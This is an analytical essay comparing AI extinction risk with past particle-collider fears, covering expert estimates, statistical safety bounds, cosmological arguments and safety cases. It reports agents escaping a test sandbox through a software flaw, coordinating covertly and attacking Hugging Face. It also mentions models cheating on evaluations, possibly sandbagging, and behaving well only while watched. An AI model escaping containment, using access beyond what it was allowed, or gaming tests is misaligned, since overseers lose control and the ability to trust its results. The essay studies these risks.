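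The collider record strengthens this objection. Physicists had specified the charge and lifetime that would make a strangelet dangerous, and had calculated how many years a black hole would need to consume the Earth. Most AI scenarios contain nothing as exact. Nobody can say how capable a system must be to escape control permanently, or which steps would lead from there to killing everyone. It seems odd to give more credit to fears nobody can specify than to the collider fears, which physicists could express in equations and which came to nothing.

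The reply is that physicists could reject the collider fears because they were so specific. A strangelet had to be negatively charged to be dangerous, so a theory predicting that strange matter is slightly positive was evidence against the danger. If the critics had said only that a collision might produce something harmful, physicists would have had no charge to calculate. Only the cosmic-ray argument would have helped, since it applies even to harmful products that nobody has thought of, provided that those made in nature would have stayed where they could do damage.

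In a paper, Vermeer and his RAND colleagues examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that anyone attempting this would have to overcome significant constraints, but that extinction "cannot be ruled out". Even if they had ruled out all three, someone could still have proposed another way it could happen.

Being hard to refute doesn't make a vague fear likely. In *Talking About LHC Safety*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2008) gives the example of a jar of tomato sauce that might contain a virus fatal to humanity, which people open anyway. Those who warn about AI therefore need some positive reason for their fear.

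Häggström sets out the argument for AI risk as three claims: people can build a machine far better than any human at whatever it takes to seize control of the world, they may do so fairly soon, and unless they take care, its goals may conflict with human welfare. These claims don't describe how the disaster would unfold, but someone playing chess against a far stronger opponent can expect to lose without knowing which moves will do it. The comparison works only if the machine is that much more capable than people and its goals conflict with theirs. Many sceptics dispute one of these points, which they can do without asking for a detailed account of the catastrophe. Häggström considers the timing much more open to reasonable debate than whether such a machine is possible.

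The physicists also investigated mechanisms that had not been demonstrated. Nobody had ever seen a strangelet or a microscopic black hole, but Brookhaven's director assembled a committee, and Giddings and Mangano analysed stable black holes, which hardly any physicist believed in.

*Apocalypse Not Now* says that scientists lost valuable time refuting the black-hole claims and that fighting the lawsuits cost millions of dollars. Nobody could do this for every fear that people invent. But the Brookhaven review took four physicists less than three months, a small effort for a $600 million machine.

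### Setting a fear aside after examining it

Carroll is right to present the evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars first. He tells the story about tomato sauce only to people who still object that nobody can be perfectly sure. If he told it first, the story would reassure people about any machine, including a dangerous one.

Price and Connelly applied the same standard to AI in response to a *Nature* editorial, which had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and dismissed such talk as "fearmongering". Their rule is that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They argued that *Nature* could not have the expertise to rule out a danger that several of the field's leading scientists took seriously. They took no side on whether the danger was real. Both had a stake in the subject, having held senior posts at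 a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, but a sceptic could accept their rule and try to show that an AI disaster is improbable enough to ignore.

The physicists could try to meet such a standard because they had well-tested theories and many natural collisions to count. AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction, as AI Impacts points out, and no theory of intelligence as well founded as nuclear physics. Known physics gave strong reason to think that black holes at RHIC were not a danger, but Hawking, Wilczek and the others wrote that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does.

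Häggström finds an eerie resemblance between the calls for further research in the 1946 report on igniting the atmosphere and in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. But the 1946 report relied on a calculation designed to exaggerate the danger, while OpenAI's relied on a judgement about one model's abilities at one time. The comparison therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Häggström's: readers can learn little from a cautious last sentence about how strong the argument before it is.

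Examining AI has produced one reassuring result. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and one of the best-known sceptics, had likewise said in Time's *Yann LeCun* that current systems certainly posed no existential risk. But both statements are about current systems, and AI companies keep building more capable ones. Bethe similarly limited his reassurance to bombs that people had already built or designed.

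Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. Brookhaven and CERN accepted that burden, at least in public, when they published their reviews before starting their machines.

### How far the experts agree

Most people cannot check the physics of strangelets, so they rely on experts, who nearly all agreed that the colliders were safe. Kapusta knew of no physicist who was truly worried about RHIC, and even Kent found no fault with the theory. Gizmodo names Martin Rees as an exception because he wrote in a book that a collider could shrink the Earth to a hot mass the size of a football stadium. But Rees had also told Ellis that he did not believe the LHC posed any risk. Nobody seems to have polled physicists formally, but those outside the laboratories could check the published calculations, and few found reason to object.

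AI researchers disagree about the conclusion itself. Axios and AI Impacts report these estimates:

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Roughly certain | A powerful AI built with current techniques killing everybody |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10 to 20% | AI causing human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
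| Two self-described AI optimists | About 1% | A catastrophic AI takeover |

The estimates in the table differ in what they predict. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include outcomes that most people survive, and only Hubinger's estimate has a date. LeCun would not belong near the top of the table, since he has called the people who predict doom "preposterous".

In late 2023, AI Impacts cited a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was between 5 and 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. That figure is old, given how much the field has changed since. The Economist found that "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, were more optimistic than AI experts.

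Recent reporting shows no sign that the gap has closed. In September 2026, Broad and Metz wrote in *AI could possibly end humanity* that many of the world's top researchers considered the fears wildly overblown. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told them such a disaster was "very far away" and that he would worry much more about an escaped virus. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, said the fear developed in a small community at Oxford whose members still interpret every event through it. Broad and Metz note that many of the believers held their views before the technology had shown much power.

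That history is a reason to discount their estimates somewhat, but people who expected a danger early may have had a good argument for it. Some of the people who now warn about AI also have a financial interest, because they work for the companies that build it. The physicists who dismissed the collider fears had an interest too, since they wanted their machines to run. Axios reports that critics called Hubinger's post fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market launch. Warning that a product is dangerous would be a strange way to market it, but a company might gain from seeming both powerful and responsible.

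Members of the public could reasonably trust physicists as a group about the safety of the LHC, but AI experts disagree about whether AI is dangerous, so anyone who wants to defer to them first has to choose which ones. This disagreement alone does not show that AI is dangerous. Experts can disagree because the evidence is thin, and further work may prove the optimists right.

### Would tiny probabilities justify anything?

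In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued for belief in God from the size of the possible reward, for his wallet and promises him an enormous payment tomorrow. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, so the mugger raises the sum until even a minuscule chance of payment makes the deal seem worthwhile. "Pascal's mugging" now refers to reasoning in which a huge possible outcome justifies an action, however unlikely that outcome is.

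The objection has some force against the strictest collider critics. Kent's stricter limit depends on counting future lives, and anyone who counted more of them could demand an even lower limit. Häggström shares this worry. A one in a million chance that an AI kills everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks that figure deserves serious weight but declines to call the risk immoral on that ground alone. He also leaves future generations out of the count, because people who believe AI may kill them and their families by 2030 hardly need to discuss lives a million years from now.

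Price answered the objection in a 2024 version of the *Nature* article that he wrote alone, arguing that the probabilities experts claim for AI risk are very far from tiny. Pascal's mugging is a puzzle about chances too small to take seriously in ordinary life, and people don't treat a 10 percent chance of death that way. Häggström makes the same point with a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1 percent chance of killing the passengers and their families. The passengers would refuse without needing a philosophical argument.

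Price and Connelly suggested commercial aviation as a starting point for setting an acceptable risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the chance of a serious accident is roughly one in 10 million per flight, which they called a very crude upper limit for AI. Applied to eight billion people, that risk still means 800 expected deaths, so Kent would have found the limit far too lenient. Hubinger's estimate is a million times higher than the aviation figure.

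A weakness of the reply is that a mugger can also claim a probability of 10 percent, and claiming it doesn't make it true. Sceptics such as Vermeer deny that the AI figures are forecasts at all. But objecting that the numbers have no basis is different from objecting that they are too small to matter.

A sceptic who rejects the 10 percent also needs another estimate, and a very small one needs strong support. Suppose the sceptic is 99 percent sure that an argument that AI cannot cause extinction is sound, and puts the risk at 5 percent if it is not. By Ord and colleagues' formula, the total risk is then 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. That is 200 times lower than Hubinger's figure, but for eight billion people it still means four million expected deaths. The sceptic can dispute the 5 percent, but would need a separate argument for a much lower figure.

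How much risk is worth taking also depends on the benefits of AI, which might save lives. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he might accept a risk of extinction as high as 2 percent, because advanced AI could help humanity survive other dangers. Aaronson calls the highest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and Häggström warns against applying it to each new system separately. If every release carried a 2 percent chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

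## Does AI have a natural experiment like the cosmic rays?

Physicists could learn about the LHC's collisions before anyone switched it on, because similar collisions had been happening in nature for billions of years. A comparable natural experiment for AI would let sceptics dismiss the fear of losing control without a theory of how intelligent machines behave. The cosmic-ray argument worked because the natural collisions met four conditions:

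- They were at least as severe as the laboratory's. Some cosmic rays have a thousand times the energy needed to match the LHC, and in places such as white dwarfs the products would stop and do their damage.
- There were far more of them. Ellis and colleagues estimated that the visible universe repeats the whole LHC programme about 3×10<sup>13</sup> times every second.
- They were independent. One collision on the Moon has no effect on the next, so each is a fresh trial.
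- Their results were visible. Astronomers could have survived the loss of a white dwarf and noticed it. (Vacuum decay fails this condition, which is why Tegmark and Bostrom had to repair that part of the argument.)

No natural trial matches a new machine exactly, so people must judge which differences matter. Jaffe and colleagues saw no reason to expect bizarre new physics from a collider that differs only slightly from what physicists have already explored. They added that no limit can be put on the risk if critics may assume anything. Likewise, an imaginary difference between past and future AI systems should not count against sceptics of AI risk. But the main difference between those systems is capability, which companies are deliberately increasing.

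### How much a clean record can show

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 141,006 cybersecurity tests on its Claude models (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). A few led to real break-ins, but none to a catastrophe.

If every run has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that N runs pass without one is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/N. After 141,006 runs without a catastrophe, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that the chance per run is below 3/141,006, or about one in 47,000.

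If the chance of a catastrophe per run were one in 47,000, another 141,006 runs by Anthropic would produce three catastrophes on average, with a 95 percent chance of at least one. As with the LHC's own years of safe running, a clean record doesn't show that another batch of the same size would be safe. To bring the upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe in the next batch down to one in 1,000, Anthropic would need a clean record 3,000 times as long as the batch, or about 420 million runs.

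The true chance may be far lower than the bound, or zero, but the reasons for thinking so have to come from somewhere else. Someone who began by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely would still put the chance of a catastrophe in the next batch at about a half.

Colliders avoided this problem because past trials vastly outnumbered the planned ones. Cosmic rays have repeated the LHC programme's collisions about 100,000 times on Earth. For any danger whose effects would have been confined to Earth, this puts the upper bound on the chance of disaster from one more programme at three in 100,000. Including cosmic-ray collisions with all the visible stars lowers the bound to about 3×10<sup>-31</sup>.

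AI systems have no natural equivalent of cosmic rays, so their safety record has to come from use. If use doubled every year, each year's use would be about as large as all earlier use combined. The upper bound on the coming year's risk of catastrophe would then never fall, however many safe years had passed.

### Why new models are not like trials

People have used AI systems an enormous number of times without a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would have been hard to miss. This record meets the condition that results be visible, but it does not clearly meet the others.

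The 3/N calculation assumes that every trial carries the same risk. The fear is about AI systems capable enough to escape human control and stay outside it. If today's models can't do that, their good record doesn't show how a model that can would behave. Relying on that record is like judging the LHC's safety by cosmic rays with too little energy to match its collisions. Those rays are much more common than the energetic ones, so N would be large, but they wouldn't show that the LHC's collisions are safe.

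An optimist can reply that each model resembles the one before it, so the record of the last is some evidence about the next. This is fair for a single small step. Over many steps the risk could still grow a great deal, and the record would always be about weaker systems. (Companies also test what each new model can do before they release it, which is a separate kind of evidence.)

The trials are not independent either. Copies of the same model share the same flaws, so a million conversations with one model are less informative than a million conversations with unrelated systems. Copies can also work together, which strangelets from separate collisions could not do. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks with software tools, took part in a cybersecurity test that ended in a real attack. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026), they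 coordinated by turning an internal store of software packages into an unauthorized message board.

Unlike a particle, an AI model also responds to information about its situation, so it may behave differently if it recognises a test. A system whose goals conflicted with its developers' would have a reason to behave well while they could still correct it. It could then produce the same clean record as a safe system, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

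Sceptics can fairly object that this makes the fear impossible to refute, because even good behaviour becomes suspicious. One answer is to examine more than behaviour. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four outside organisations access to its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Another, Goodfire, will analyse models during training. Reassuring results from this work would be better evidence of safety than many more conversations without incident.

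Anthropic's break-ins involved the opposite confusion. According to Gallagher and colleagues, Claude attacked real organisations because it mistook them for part of the test. This shows that a model's actions can depend on how it interprets its situation, and that testers can't assume it will do so correctly. It is not evidence that the models were hiding anything.

### Animals, people and organisations

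The intelligence that existed before computers is weak evidence that AI is safe. A sceptic might count every clever creature as a safe trial, since billions of people have lived, some much cleverer than others, and none has taken over the world. But even the cleverest person needs sleep and can't make working copies of themselves. The gap between one person and another is also small compared with the gap between people and the machine Häggström has in mind.

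The arrival of humans among the other animals is a closer match, but it happened only once and went badly for many species. People wiped out the passenger pigeon without meaning to, and the survival of wild chimpanzees now depends largely on what people decide. Posner's warning about chimpanzees drew on this comparison. The comparison is also weak evidence for the fear, because evolution shaped humans to compete for food and territory, while companies train AI systems to be useful to people.

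Governments, armies and large companies are better candidates for a natural experiment. They can do things that no individual can, and they often pursue aims that harm outsiders, yet humanity has survived. But they are made of people, who need the same air and food as everyone else and can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic. An AI system that ran without human staff would lack these constraints.

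There have also been too few organisations for their record to rule out a large risk from AI. Suppose a historian counted 10,000 powerful organisations, none of which had caused human extinction. The upper bound on the risk from each would be three in 10,000. Even if AI systems were no more dangerous than these organisations, 1,000 of them could carry a combined risk of 26 percent within that bound. The organisations are also not independent trials, since rivals of similar strength have often held each other in check. And the record is clean only if extinction is the only harm counted, because governments have killed millions of people.

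This history still gives some reason to hope that AI can be controlled, although it does not provide a numerical estimate of the risk. People have learned to use courts, elections, audits and competition to restrain organisations far more powerful than any individual, and some of those methods may work on AI.

### No alien machines in the sky

Other civilisations may already have built advanced AI many times, which would provide a natural experiment. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) cites an argument that a superintelligent AI would tend to expand and gather resources unless its makers carefully designed it not to. If many civilisations had built such machines, some should be visible by now or have already reached the Earth. Astronomers have seen no sign of them.

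Gregory Lewis used this silence in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). The Great Filter is whatever stops nearly all matter in the universe from becoming life that spreads between the stars. People who fear AI sometimes suggest that it is the filter, because it kills civilisations before they can spread. Lewis replied that a hostile AI which then spread would be visible, so it can't explain an empty sky. Katja Grace had made a related argument in *sia says ai is no big threat*. She argued that if an AI from Earth were going to take over the reachable universe, we would be roughly the first civilisation to get this far among those close enough to have been noticed, which would be surprising.

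But the silence is mostly evidence about how often machines expand through space, not how often they destroy their makers. An empty sky suggests that few civilisations have built advanced AI, that such AI rarely expands visibly, or both, but it doesn't show which. Physicists could count cosmic rays, but nobody knows how many civilisations there have been. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) began with estimates of how often civilisations like ours appear that ranged over 110 powers of ten. At the low end, nobody but us has ever come close to building an AI, and the experiment has never taken place. Lewis conceded that intelligent life might be almost impossibly rare and still have only a one in ten chance of surviving AI. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, an optimist's essay on the same puzzle, also allows that humanity may be unique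 and the universe a poor guide.

An AI could also kill its makers and stay on their planet, which would leave the sky just as silent. Garrett proposes something like this in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), where AI ends or destabilises civilisations before they can settle a second planet, and he reads the silence as a warning. An AI might also spread unnoticed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that it could have good reasons to send out small probes and archives without building anything conspicuous. A friendly AI that expanded would be as visible as a hostile one, so the silence is evidence against both.

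Civilisations may also have tried to build a friendly AI for their own protection and lost control of it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Miller and Felton, who thought the lack of any trace was evidence that this had not happened repeatedly. They also gave the counterargument that earlier civilisations may have found such an AI too difficult or too dangerous to attempt.

### Only the unconquered can look

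Observer selection makes the silence even harder to interpret. Robin Hanson and three colleagues point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that a civilisation can see an empty universe only if it appears before fast-expanding aliens fill it. We could only have evolved somewhere such aliens had not yet reached.

How much this matters depends on how fast the expansions travel. Olson and Ord's model covers every expansion that started early enough for its light to have reached us. If expansions travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, a share v<sup>3</sup> of them would already have overrun our part of space, and we would see the remaining 1 − v<sup>3</sup>. We would see 87.5 percent of them coming at half the speed of light, but only 0.3 percent at 99.9 percent of the speed of light. An expansion that started 100,000 light years away and travelled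 at that higher speed would be visible for only about 100 years before it reached us.

A reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a forum version of Lewis's post, concluded that any young civilisation should expect an empty sky if machines spread that fast. Another reader replied that the universe would then have filled up early, and most civilisations with empty skies would have arisen long before ours. This argument is much like Tegmark and Bostrom's use of the Earth's late formation. It means the empty sky is still some evidence, though much weaker than a simple look at the sky suggests.

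The conclusion also depends on how we reason from our own existence. Olson and Ord use the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to universes that contain more observers in our position. There are more such observers where few civilisations expand, because expanding civilisations leave less room for new ones. If we initially thought it equally likely that one in two civilisations like ours expands or that one in 20 does, the assumption would make the lower figure ten times as likely, giving it a probability of about 91 percent. A survey that found no aliens would not change this estimate.

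Grace uses the same assumption to argue that an AI from Earth is unlikely to take over the universe. But in Olson and Ord's model, the assumption makes every independent reason a civilisation might fail to expand more likely, including extinction. It is therefore some reason to worry less about an AI that would spread through space and more about one that would kill everybody and go no further. Olson and Ord acknowledge reasons to doubt the assumption. Grace found that under a rival assumption, the answer depends on whether AIs count as observers.

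### What the 2026 incidents add

People have now observed some of the early steps towards a loss of control of AI, whereas nobody has observed even the first step of a collider disaster.

In the most serious known case, between July 8 and July 13, 2026, 700 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package software to get out, according to ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky*. Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Anthropic, Google and Meta have also acknowledged that their models entered real systems without authorization, but they traced the incidents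 to tests mistakenly left connected to the internet.

The same ITPro article, an opinion piece, finds all this rather silly and argues that the agents were software doing what it had been directed to do, and that the lesson is to check the settings. That describes the misconfigured tests well, but OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions that were in place. It is also not very reassuring that they were pursuing their assigned task, because the danger Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe can come from a machine that doesn't rebel but pursues a goal by means its makers would have forbidden.

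California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI on November 16, also rejected the idea of a science-fiction revolt. He blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. If he is right, better management could prevent many such incidents, but that is reassuring only if management improves. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI company had found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which notes that no court has tested the allegations.

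The incidents also show that the results of AI trials are less visible than they seem. Some of Anthropic's break-ins dated from April, but the company found them only when it searched in July, after OpenAI's disclosure. That search relied on AI and missed a fourth incident, from January, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies often disclosed such cases weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). Everyone would know about a catastrophe, but the count of smaller failures is still uncertain and can only rise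 as people find more.

Bonta's office counts at least 80 incidents at OpenAI, and none became a catastrophe, which is evidence for the optimists. If the incidents were independent and equally dangerous, the chance of such an incident becoming a catastrophe would be below about 4 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That bound is weak, and it does not apply to incidents with more capable models. An essay in Noema asked what would have to happen for extinction by a rogue AI to become a realistic threat rather than a hypothetical one. Agents have now escaped a test and coordinated an attack, but nobody has seen a system that people could not stop, or one that could survive without the computers and electricity people provide.

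Optimists can say that people contained these failures and learned from them. OpenAI has tightened its controls on agents and isolated its tests more strictly, and its review has found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic said it was optimistic about avoiding similar risks in future. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared AI safety to car safety, which society improved with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws without banning driving.

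This is how most technologies became safe, and it is a better argument than the clean record alone. It works as long as each failure leaves people able to correct the next one, as car crashes always have. An optimist about AI has to expect that smaller failures will give enough warning before one that nobody can correct, and that companies will act on the warning in time. OpenAI has conceded that it could have responded sooner to the warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

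## Can limits on what AI can do bound the risk?

The Brookhaven reviewers could dismiss black holes at RHIC without a natural experiment. They calculated that gravity was too weak to form one by a factor of 10^22, a gap too large for any plausible mistake to close. Sceptics of AI risk would not need a record of safe use if theory showed a similar gap between the abilities of the best possible AI and those needed to take control from people. If theory showed no such gap, they could look for one in tests of what existing models can do.

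### Energy, chips and the speed of light

Physics sets a minimum on the energy used in computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release about 3×10<sup>-21</sup> joules of heat at room temperature. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10<sup>15</sup> simple calculations a second on 700 watts, or about 7×10<sup>-13</sup> joules each. Even if each calculation erases 10,000 bits, the chip uses more than 20,000 times the minimum. Engineers may never get close to Landauer's limit, but it leaves them a lot of room to make chips more efficient.

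The human brain shows that this limit is far too high to provide safety. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so the brains of 10,000 people working together use 200 kilowatts, about as much electricity as 170 American homes. Physics therefore allows a 200-kilowatt system to work out anything those people could work out together, although nobody knows how to build a machine that efficient.

Today's chips use more power than a brain, but companies have plenty of it. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, though many estimates fall between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> calculations a second. A data centre drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor, could run roughly 700,000 H100 chips if cooling and other equipment doubled the power each chip needs. Those chips would match the computing of 700,000 brains on a middle estimate and 7,000 on the highest.

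A takeover might require much more computing and much more intelligence, which are not the same thing. But to bound the risk, someone would have to show that a takeover requires more computing than the power supply can support. Physicists could calculate both how concentrated energy must be to form a black hole and how concentrated RHIC could make it. For AI, researchers can calculate only how much computing the power supply can support, because nobody knows how much a takeover would require.

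Chips and electricity limit how fast AI can grow, since a new power station takes years to build, but better methods can partly get around that limit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the company using AI in its own research, though it called that figure very uncertain.

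The speed of light is even less of an obstacle. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and take 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. In that time a signal in an optical fibre covers 300 kilometres, so a machine as wide as a small country could coordinate its parts as quickly as a brain does. A signal can reach the far side of the Earth through fibre in about a tenth of a second, roughly half the time a person takes to react to a flash of light. Signal delay would matter to a machine spread across several planets, but not to one on Earth.

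### Diminishing returns and chaos

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that extra intelligence stops being useful. Extra computing certainly brings diminishing returns on one measure, how well a model predicts text. Developers find that each further improvement requires multiplying the computing. If ten times the computing cuts the error by a tenth, halving the error takes nearly four million times the computing.

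Diminishing returns still allow progress, however, and a small improvement in predicting text can go with a large improvement in writing software. They would keep people safe only if progress stopped before machines became able to take control. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on the food people could gather, so there is no obvious reason why more intelligence should stop being useful near our level. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing or data would seriously slow Anthropic over the following 12 months, but METR had little confidence in that finding.

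In some tasks, skill beyond a certain level makes no difference. A careful child can always force a draw at noughts and crosses, even against a superintelligent machine. If seizing control of the world were like that, for instance because people could always cut the power, greater intelligence would not help. In chess, by contrast, computers kept improving long after they had beaten the best human players. Real conflicts are probably a mix of the two, and no theory gives the proportions.

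Chaos sets a firmer limit, because small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system such as the weather. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten days, and measuring them a million times more precisely extends it by about twenty. No machine, however intelligent, could foresee every human response to a plan that takes years to unfold.

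The limits that chaos puts on prediction rule out some stories about all-knowing machines, but a takeover might not depend on long forecasts. A pilot can land in unpredictable gusts by correcting course as they come. An AI could also adjust to events as they happen, and it might do so faster than its opponents. Chaos would also make the AI harder for them to predict.

### What no program can check

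Mathematicians have proved other limits that sound relevant. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no general method can determine whether a program will eventually stop, and in 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do.

Suppose someone has written a checker that can tell whether any program will ever delete a certain file. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code. This program deletes the file if the checker predicts that it never will, and stops without touching the file if the checker predicts that it will. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

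This limits what people can prove but not what the mischievous program can do, so it can't bound the risk from AI the way weak gravity bounds the risk from colliders. If anything, it rules out one possible source of reassurance, a universal test for whether an AI is safe.

The theorem doesn't show that AI is dangerous either. Engineers can prove things about particular programs, especially ones they wrote with proof in mind, and they can refuse to run any they can't verify. Today's AI models are hard to verify for a more practical reason, which is that training produces billions of numbers that nobody designed to be checkable. An AI trying to build a more capable successor would face the same theorem, and might hesitate for the same reason people do.

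### Arguing that a model is not able

Since theory does not exclude the danger, developers have relied mainly on measurement. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI companies did. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the idea to the risk of an AI catastrophe and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

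- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: it might be able to, but the measures around it would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause one despite those measures, but it would not.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge that it is safe, at a stage when AI has become much more powerful.

An inability argument has three premises: causing the harm would require a certain ability, the system did not show that ability in tests, and the tests would have revealed the ability if the system had it. The argument that RHIC would not produce black holes had a similar form, with theory in place of tests. But RHIC's magnets permanently limited its energy, while a test of an AI model covers only that model, and the result can become outdated if someone finds a better way to use the model.

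OpenAI relied on inability when it judged in 2023 that GPT-4 probably could not copy itself and gather resources. In 2025 METR assessed whether OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, could pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains how METR supported the third premise. An AI reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, though the review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR called this a big step forward but warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

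*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities, for example because it crosses none of a set of capability thresholds. It predicted that if capabilities kept growing, systems would eventually cross such thresholds, and developers would instead have to argue that the dangerous abilities would not lead to unacceptable harm.

### When the tasks ran out

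METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected the record to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two and a half months after its predecessor. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, since the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks, and for many of them it had only guessed how long a person would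 need.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the next model to set a record, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and that only five of the 228 tasks took people that long. With so few tasks of that length, METR could give only a lower limit on what the model could do, and an inability argument needs an upper one. In June METR could not produce a robust figure at all for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert attributes to the model cheating.

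The horizons also make some of the progress look more even than it was. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to be careful about extending the early trend. It doesn't restore the margin of safety, because outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length, and recent models have been improving on the harder tasks.

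METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) described the abilities relevant to AI research as growing fast and "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that progress was still exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement.

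### From High to Critical

OpenAI's thresholds support a similar conclusion about cybersecurity. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could create unprecedented ones, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

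In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could reach its High level for cybersecurity, Bloomberg reported (Coulton, *OpenAI*, 2025). On August 7, 2026, it decided that a coming model, Astra, might reach the higher Critical level. It required its strictest security for all work on Astra, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that a significant number of training and testing jobs had to stop until engineers could move them to better-protected computers. On September 1, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

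In August, OpenAI said that Astra models "may have a critical level of cyber capability". An inability argument fails as soon as developers can't rule an ability out, which can happen well before a model has it. In its 2024 sketches of future safety cases, Anthropic imagined developers in this position. They could not rule out that the model had a catastrophic ability, though it might lack it, or that it could hide its abilities during tests. The failure of an inability argument, like a weak upper bound, is not evidence that a disaster is coming.

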